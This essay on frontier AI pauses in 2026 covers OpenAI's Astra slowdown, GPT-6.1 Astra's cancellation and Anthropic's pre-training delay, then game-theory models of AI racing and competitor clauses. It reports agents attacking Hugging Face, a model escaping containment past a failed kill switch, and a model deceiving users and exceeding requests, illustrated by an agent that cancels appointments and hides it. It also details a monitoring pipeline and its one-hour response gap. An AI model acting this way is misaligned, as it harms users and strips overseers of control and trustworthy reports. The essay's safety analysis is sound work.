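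One of the two causes of OpenAI's first pause of 2026 was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff restored a limited, safer way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could restart.

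The other cause was Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the attack. On August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow down.

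On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause in its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. It didn't say what test result would be good enough to resume, so that decision rested on its own judgement.

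OpenAI used the time to cut risky work off from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had missed some of the runs in which models used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level below Critical. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. In the most serious cases, staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the first detection.

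Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises the familiar concern that a model's written reasoning may not reveal its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their aims. The detectors address this concern better because they don't rely on what the model writes.

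Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also questions whether a temporary pause would be enough.

The slowdown on Astra was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI also kept the most advanced cyber abilities from the general public. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Outsiders don't know when OpenAI had originally meant to launch Astra, so they can't tell how much the slowdown set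 it back relative to competitors.

### A second pause in September

By early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was considering a voluntary safety pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals, and he discussed it at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui thought it might be hard to get the rivals to agree.

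OpenAI soon halted work on its own again, pausing training of its most powerful models after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

The escape came 33 days after OpenAI described its new security measures. This suggests that the two-week pause in August was too short to find unknown weaknesses. It doesn't show that the pause was useless, since OpenAI had said at the time that it was only starting to put some of the measures in place. The failed kill switch was arguably more worrying than the escape, because OpenAI's new procedure depended on staff pausing a suspicious run within half an hour of an alert, which only works if the run stops on command.

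### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, the company confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the launch was off, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

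Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a time for a meeting. The agent can see the person's email and calendar, and it cancels two other appointments, then reports only that it has found a slot. The agent has exceeded its authority by cancelling the appointments and hidden this from the one person who could fix it, and each failing makes the other more dangerous.

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. People check on such a model less often, so they depend more on it to stay within bounds and report accurately. Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of both, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

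OpenAI's framework had required the slowdown on Astra, but it didn't require this decision, because none of its capability thresholds covers a tendency to deceive users. The company's leadership cancelled a major product anyway because of how the model behaved. That is encouraging, but the leadership could decide differently next time without breaking a rule about thresholds.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show that the predecessor was safe. Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 2 of every 100 tasks and the new one in 3. Rejecting the new model leaves the old one on sale with its failure rate unchanged.

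The cancellation hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old and OpenAI had released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers who wanted something newer could go to Anthropic, which released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation.

After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a summary of the *Journal*'s report. In mid-November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, two to seven weeks after the original model would have come out, so for customers the cancellation amounted to a short delay.

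Better scores on the two failed tests wouldn't be enough to show that OpenAI had fixed the problem in the successor. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, made this point the day after the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A developer can train a model to do well on the tests that exposed a fault without removing the cause. Barez wants evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests. For the meeting example, OpenAI could give the successor unfamiliar tasks with different kinds of access, then compare its reports with the logs of what it did.

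### Anthropic's pre-training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage announcing the delay, in which Amodei says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

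Anthropic paused before pre-training, but some press coverage described a delayed release, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Pausing that early has an advantage, because there are no weights to steal yet.

Anthropic has also held back finished models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse weren't good enough. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of another model while continuing tests and strengthening its monitoring.

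Anthropic may extend the pre-training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. As with OpenAI's largest run, the company itself decides what counts as satisfactory. "Better security for the weights" could at least be turned into a condition that outsiders can check, such as a team of hired attackers failing to copy the weights. Enough progress on alignment is harder to define.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half the lead. The loss may be smaller than that, since researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, which could make the model they then train better.

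OpenAI responded within hours with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

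Anthropic's review before internal use is brief, so without the two-week wait, a model with a hidden fault could help design its successor before anyone had properly tested the finished version. The wait gives testers some time with that version first.

But a 14-day wait slows research very little. If a new model made Anthropic's researchers 20% faster than the old one did (an invented figure), working at their old speed for those 14 days would lose them the equivalent of about 3 days' work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, researchers would lose 12 to 18 days' work.

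The longer wait would be much more useful for safety, because two weeks gives testers little chance to find faults that appear only over long tasks or after heavy use. If a 14-day delay hurts Anthropic as little as this example suggests, the company could probably run a longer trial. But it may be reluctant to wait much longer while its competitors don't wait at all.

### What holding back cost

OpenAI estimated in its August statement that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. On that estimate, computers that could do 1,200 hours of work without monitoring can do 1,000 hours with it, or about 17% less. The percentage varies a lot between tasks, and it doesn't apply to the computing power OpenAI uses to update a model's weights during training.

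The computing power used for monitoring could have served more customers instead. By September 11, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. OpenAI also said that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it didn't give a sum.

Anthropic's largest measurable sacrifice may be staff time. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that such moves make the announcement more than a delay. The reassignments also continue after the six weeks are over, when the training computers are busy again.

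Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on the Nasdaq that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, had imagined a pause that cost the company perhaps $2 billion in valuation a day. At that rate, six weeks would cost $84 billion.

In the imagined case, several of Anthropic's arguments for the safety of its models fail at once, and the company can't deploy one model or finish training the next until it fixes them. The real delay, by contrast, was planned, fairly short and, according to Amodei, not a response to bad news. The rise in the share price is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic found something alarming and had to stop without knowing for how long. Share prices also move for many reasons, and it's hard to tell from one morning's trading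 what the delay will eventually cost.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can see some of this, including the head start it lost in 2022. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

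### Can outsiders trust the reasons?

People outside these companies mostly have to rely on the companies' own explanations for stopping. Barez welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted to know how OpenAI had decided on it, and argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by staying in scope. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

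A company that can't get enough chips might well prefer to describe a slowdown as a safety measure. Siddiqui's headline called OpenAI's position a "pinkie promise", and his article discussed the talk of a safety pause alongside the company's shortage of computing power. That shortage doesn't explain the August pause very well, though, because it came from customers using Astra, which OpenAI released only after the pause.

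Anthropic had reasons to want good publicity in November. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours had also spread that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hasn't confirmed them, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as overblown or mistaken. Outsiders cannot independently check Amodei's explanation, though the rumours don't show that it is false.

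OpenAI probably did not cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for publicity, because it confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper had reported it, and then had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the one already on sale. A decision that improves a company's image can also lower risk. Amodei openly wants attention for Anthropic's precautions because he thinks other companies copy them when job applicants, customers and the press take notice, a process he calls a "race to the top".

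Some of these doubts would be fairly easy to settle. The METR team inside Anthropic could confirm whether the company had planned to start pre-training in November, and could report in January what had improved. Companies could also state their conditions for resuming when they announce a pause, so that outsiders could tell whether they had met those conditions or had become impatient.

### Whether the pauses were long enough

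Denis Newman-Griffis, who researches AI in health at the University of Sheffield, doubts that slowdowns led by companies achieve much. He said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see, and that governments should set enforceable limits instead. The events of 2026 only partly support him. OpenAI did stop training and withhold a model, but it had to stop again within weeks of its first pause, and its decisions did not bind other developers.

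The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a more basic criticism. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's announcement a step in the right direction but says it doesn't go far enough. The group doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

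Amodei considers a full stop both impossible and undesirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay benefits such as new medicines. He also believes that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

How long a company should pause depends on what it needs to fix. Six weeks may be enough to close known gaps in the security of a model's weights or to extend monitoring to work that was not being monitored. It is very unlikely to be enough to solve an open scientific problem, such as how to tell whether a model that behaves well in every test would still behave well with far more power. If Lifland is right that alignment depends on solving problems like that, a series of six-week delays would make each model somewhat safer without making the most dangerous ones safe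 enough to build.

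## When going first lowers the total risk

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone in 2026, and neither could stop a competitor from using the time. A developer in that position may argue that waiting is more dangerous because someone less careful will launch first. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, called this dilemma the AI deployment problem. A company that rushes out a very powerful system might cause a global catastrophe, but one that moves too slowly may just give a less cautious company time to cause it. In the minefield of the title, a single mine can endanger every racer, so even a careful racer is at risk from the others' mistakes.

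Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would together stay strong enough to contain incautious ones. He thought that if the cautious developers gave up AI development, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. He wanted a cautious developer to launch only when a catastrophe was unlikely, and then to launch quickly, so that its systems could help protect everyone, for example by finding and repairing security flaws. He wrote that, in theory, a company should launch if holding back is riskier than launching, but he warned that companies would find it easy to believe that their own systems were the safer ones.

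### A worked comparison

A small calculation shows what the argument for going first depends on. It uses invented values and involves one company with a dangerous model and one less careful rival.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that the company causes a catastrophe if it launches now | 5% |
| a′ | The same chance if it does more safety work first | 1% |
| b | Chance that the rival's launch causes a catastrophe | 20% |
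| p | Chance that the rival launches | 50% |
| d | Displacement, the chance that the company's launch now prevents the rival's | 50% |
| s | Speed-up, the rise in p if the company's launch spurs the rival on | 0 |

If the company waits, the rival has a 50% chance of launching and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which is a 10% risk overall. The world then has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from the rival and a 99% chance of avoiding one from the company's own later launch. Multiplying the two gives an 89.1% chance of avoiding both, so the total risk is 10.9%.

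If the company launches now, its own launch is more dangerous, and the world gets past it with a probability of only 95%. But displacement halves the danger from the rival to 5%. Multiplying 95% by 95% gives 90.25%, so the total risk is 9.75%. The company has made the world slightly safer by launching a model five times as dangerous as the one it could have launched later. (Both totals are enormous, and a lower total doesn't by itself justify a launch.)

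In symbols, the total risk is:

- if the company launches now, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − (1 − d)(p + s)b)
- if the company waits, 1 − (1 − a′)(1 − pb)

Now suppose the launch alarms the rival's managers, and they rush out their own model. If this raises the chance of a rival launch by 20 percentage points, the risk from the rival after displacement is 7% instead of 5%. The total risk of launching rises to 11.65%, which makes waiting safer.

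| Case | Total risk if the company launches now | Total risk if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 9.75% | 10.9% |
| Speed-up of 20 percentage points | 11.65% | 10.9% |
| No displacement | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| Rival's launch only as dangerous as the company's (b = 5%) | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Rival certain to launch whatever happens (p = 100%, d = 0) | 24% | 20.8% |

When the risks are fairly small, launching first is safer if the extra danger from hurrying, a − a′, is less than the danger it removes from the rival, which is roughly b × (dp − (1 − d)s). With the starting values, launching first adds 4 percentage points of risk and removes 5, so it is safer. With the speed-up, it removes only 3, so it is no longer safer.

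The case for launching is fragile even with the starting values. It fails if displacement is below about 38%, if the speed-up is more than about 12 points, or if the company's own risk is above about 6.2%.

The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats the two possible catastrophes as independent and equally bad, and it includes only two of the company's options. A company could also give its model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That might reduce the harm a rival could do while adding less danger than a full launch.

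### Displacement and speed-up

Without displacement or speed-up, the rival is equally dangerous whether the company launches or waits. Launching now is therefore worse than waiting whenever a exceeds a′, however reckless the rival is.

The argument for going first works only if the rival's launch is likely but preventable, and the company's launch would help prevent it. A common version of the argument fails this test. A manager who says "they will launch whatever we do" is claiming that p is 100%, but also that d is zero, because nothing the company does will stop the rival. Going first then adds the company's own danger without reducing the rival's.

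A company's launch could make a rival's launch less likely by taking the customers and investors that the rival needs. It could also make the rival's model less harmful, for example if defenders use the company's model to repair software before the rival's model can attack it. Halving that harm lowers the total risk as much as preventing half of the rival's launches.

Recent launches show little sign that the largest developers deter each other from launching. Rivals soon matched Claude Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Claude Fable 5.1. These examples can't rule out that some launches were deterred, because a launch that never happened is hard to notice. There is better evidence that going first reduced harm, since Anthropic's partners fixed many flaws before attackers could download a comparable model.

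Events in late 2025 provide more evidence of speed-up. Qi (2026) points out in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models between November 12 and 24, 2025. New chips or a shared sales season could also explain the timing. But the next month, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "Code Red" and moved resources to speed up the company's response.

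*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the laboratory. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A simplified game can't predict what a company's board will do, but it supports the worry that launching first may make a rival less careful as well as faster. That would raise b as well as p in the calculation.

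In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. People who favour racing often see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

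### What a company can know, and what it is tempted to misjudge

A company knows most about a because it can test its own model, although those tests can miss hidden misalignment or gaps in the filters. The figure for a′ is less certain because it is a forecast of what safety work will achieve. To estimate b, the company can test the rival's public models and read its safety framework, but it usually can't examine the model the rival is about to launch. The company can estimate p from the rival's past releases and chip purchases.

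Nobody can directly observe d or s, even afterwards. If the company launches and the rival follows a month later, nobody can be sure what the rival would have done otherwise.

Someone who wants to launch will be tempted to underestimate their own risk (a), overestimate the rival's risk (b), the chance of a rival launch (p) and displacement (d), and forget about the speed-up (s). All five errors favour launching, and they add up. Suppose the company believes the starting values, but its own risk is really 6%, the rival's is 16%, the chance of a rival launch is 45%, displacement is 40% and the speed-up is 5 points. Although each error is small, together they lead the company to think that launching lowers the total risk from 10.9% to 9.75%, when it really raises the risk from 8.1% to 10.5%.

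An estimate that combines high displacement with no speed-up is especially suspicious. A launch important enough to make a rival give up is probably also important enough to make it hurry, so a company that expects rivals only to give up has to explain why.

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they also feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, a project leader, would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong theory. Designers of a later hydrogen bomb did make such a mistake, and the bomb was two and a half times as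 powerful as they had calculated.

The physicists also overestimated the threat of a German bomb. According to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, Hitler decided against a bomb programme, partly because he had heard about the danger of an uncontrolled reaction. The rival's p was far lower than the Americans had reason to believe when they started.

The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each believes the other's chance is 20%. Each could conclude that it should go first. If both launch, the total risk is nearly 10%, compared with about 2% if both had finished their safety work before launching.

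With more developers, there are more chances for someone to make this mistake. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that they should go first, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Fear of losing can also make people accept more risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

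### Racing to the Precipice

The worked comparison mostly treats the rival's plans as a fixed probability. Game theorists instead ask what happens when every developer chooses its best response to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential example, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

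If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth e times the safety level to the team, because the prize is worthless after a disaster. But in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, its chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

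The table applies the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 1.5. At that value, the largest possible capability gap between two teams is somewhat bigger than the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
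| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The danger falls when teams care less about losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a similar quantity, the size of the winner's advantage, in a game between two countries. A country that would do almost as well by losing safely as by winning safely has little reason to accept the 15% chance of catastrophe that the paper assigns to a winner that raced.

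If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

All of this assumes that only the winner's safety level matters, because the first AI ends the race. In the worked comparison, that would mean displacement of 100%. The total risk would then be 5% for launching and 10.9% for waiting, so the argument for going first would be very strong. But every team would have the same reason to hurry, and Armstrong and colleagues show how dangerous the resulting race could become. So far, no launch has put the other leading developers out of the race. An AI that could stop its competitors would fit the assumption much better than a chatbot does.

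### When the loosest competitor sets the risk

Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, assumes that every developer ends up with a product. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but loosening them past an unknown tipping point, which is the same for every developer, causes a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

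In this situation, a developer that is more careful than a rival can relax its restrictions to the rival's level without adding any risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All the developers therefore choose the same level in equilibrium, and how loose that level is depends on whoever most wants to win. Complete recklessness is always a possible equilibrium, because no developer can lower the risk by being careful alone.

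The safest equilibrium is riskier when a small advantage has a larger effect on who wins. Suppose the developer most eager to win values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a product that is 10% stronger wins with odds of about 4 to 3, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 4.5% with five. If the same product wins with odds of about 17 to 1, the chances rise to 42% and 32%.

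The risk falls as more developers join because relaxing safety slightly is less likely to beat four opponents than one, while a catastrophe is still fatal to the developer that causes it. This holds as long as even the developer most eager to win would refuse a coin toss between winning and catastrophe.

Polborn's central assumption fits some dangers better than others. People who want help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest filters, so a second model with equally weak filters may add little risk. The argument that "they are doing it anyway" is strongest here. With loss of control, however, a second powerful system could fail in its own way even if the first stays under control, so a careful company that copies its rival does add danger.

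### The timing of a release

Qi studies when two equally careful firms will release their products. Both start at the same time, and their products get better and safer the longer they work on them, though the gains shrink over time. The first to release takes 70% of the market, and both firms value later income less than earlier income.

In Qi's numerical example, competition brings the release forward to time 0.38, in arbitrary units. A firm with no competitors would wait until 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. The product's quality at these times is 32%, 91% and 93% of the maximum, and releasing at 0.38 does more than fifty times as much harm as releasing at 2.40. The firm with no competitors ignores harm to the public and still releases close to the best time for society, so firms in the example release too early mostly because they fear that someone else will go first.

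One step in Qi's argument, that both firms release at time 0.38, is doubtful. On the example's figures, a firm whose rival releases then earns about 0.15 by releasing too, but about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and selling a much better product to the remaining 30% of the market. If this is right, a company that has already lost the race to be first should have less reason to rush, which is the opposite of what the laboratory experiment found.

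Qi also concludes that more firms make the race worse, whereas Polborn finds that the race is most dangerous with two. They differ because they divide the market differently. In Qi's version, the leader keeps 70% regardless of the number of firms and the others share the rest, so following becomes less attractive as more firms join. With three firms, the example's release time falls to about 0.17. A regulator deciding whether to welcome another developer would need to know which assumption about the market is more accurate.

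The most important assumption is that a better product is also safer. This is reasonable for bugs and weak filters, which engineers can fix with more time, but wrong for dangerous abilities, because a company that spends the extra months making its model more capable may make it more dangerous. In the worked comparison, waiting lowers the risk from 5% to 1% only because the company spends the time on safety.

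### How rivals respond when one company waits

Someone who says "if we wait, they will go first" may assume that waiting won't change what the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that developers in such a race ignore the danger of catastrophe, however large it is. A catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser alike, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares launching first with letting a rival launch. This is true only if the rival will launch a similar system anyway. If one company's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

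*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint might lower the risk of catastrophe. In its example, three equally careful developers each spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable, and together they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, an illustrative figure borrowed from the AI Futures Project. If one developer almost stops this research, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%.

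The rivals slow down because the commercial prize matters less to them when a competitor drops back, while the catastrophe is as bad as before. One company's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of what joint restraint would. However, when one of three developers slows only slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of each company's value, but speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times, so a modest change in that assumption could reverse the response to a small slowdown.

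*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms care only about profit. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, holding back to the pace of safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed indefinitely is not. In between, either outcome is possible, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to.

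In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, the leader would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down while its rival raced, so it keeps racing. Both firms would earn more if they both slowed down. Faster safety research makes that easier to achieve. If its pace rises from half to nine-tenths of the firms' top speed, the level of danger needed to keep both firms restrained falls by four-fifths.

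Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn later, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond, each can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing so. A company that waits in the hope that its rival will wait too should therefore let the rival see what it is doing internally.

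## Company rules that take competitors into account

A developer can decide in advance how it will respond to less careful rivals by including a competitor clause in its safety framework. Such a clause makes the company's duties depend on what other developers do. The usual rationale is that strict safeguards on one model protect few people when an equally capable model without them is already available, rather than that an early launch will prevent a rival's.

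### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
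- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The condition on overall risk is the hardest to meet. In the invented example of 20 would-be attackers, suppose a rival releases a model as capable as OpenAI's, with filters that stop 60% of the dangerous help, while OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could loosen its filters until they stopped 65% and still be more protective than the rival. If all 20 attackers would use the rival's model anyway, expected deaths would not change. But if 5 of them would use OpenAI's, perhaps because they have never heard of the rival, expected deaths would rise from about 272 a year to about 349. OpenAI would have to know how attackers choose between models and decide whether 77 more expected deaths a year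 is a "meaningful" increase.

The clause drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment partly answers these critics, because the company can't use the clause quietly without breaking its own rule. But the clause adds no approval step, so the decision would presumably go through OpenAI's usual process, in which the chief executive has the main say.

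### Similar rules at other companies

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found in October 2025 that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their frameworks, explicitly or by implication. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained why. The table shows the other four.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
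| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | How well it protects the weights |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critically dangerous |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, and at what level |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, which might include other models | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

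Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It removed that line in September.

OpenAI's clause lowers the safeguards for a model already judged dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take competitors' models into account earlier, as part of deciding whether their own model is dangerous. A Meta model reaches the critical threshold only if an attack would not happen without it. Once a rival has released a model that makes the attack possible, an equally capable Meta model might never reach the threshold, so Meta would have no safeguards to lower and nothing to announce. A comparison built into the threshold is therefore harder for outsiders to notice than an explicit clause.

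Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does use a comparison, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a company can't use a careless competitor as an excuse.

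### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models

OpenAI applied marginal-risk reasoning in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Since anyone could retrain them, OpenAI first tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on competition problems in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

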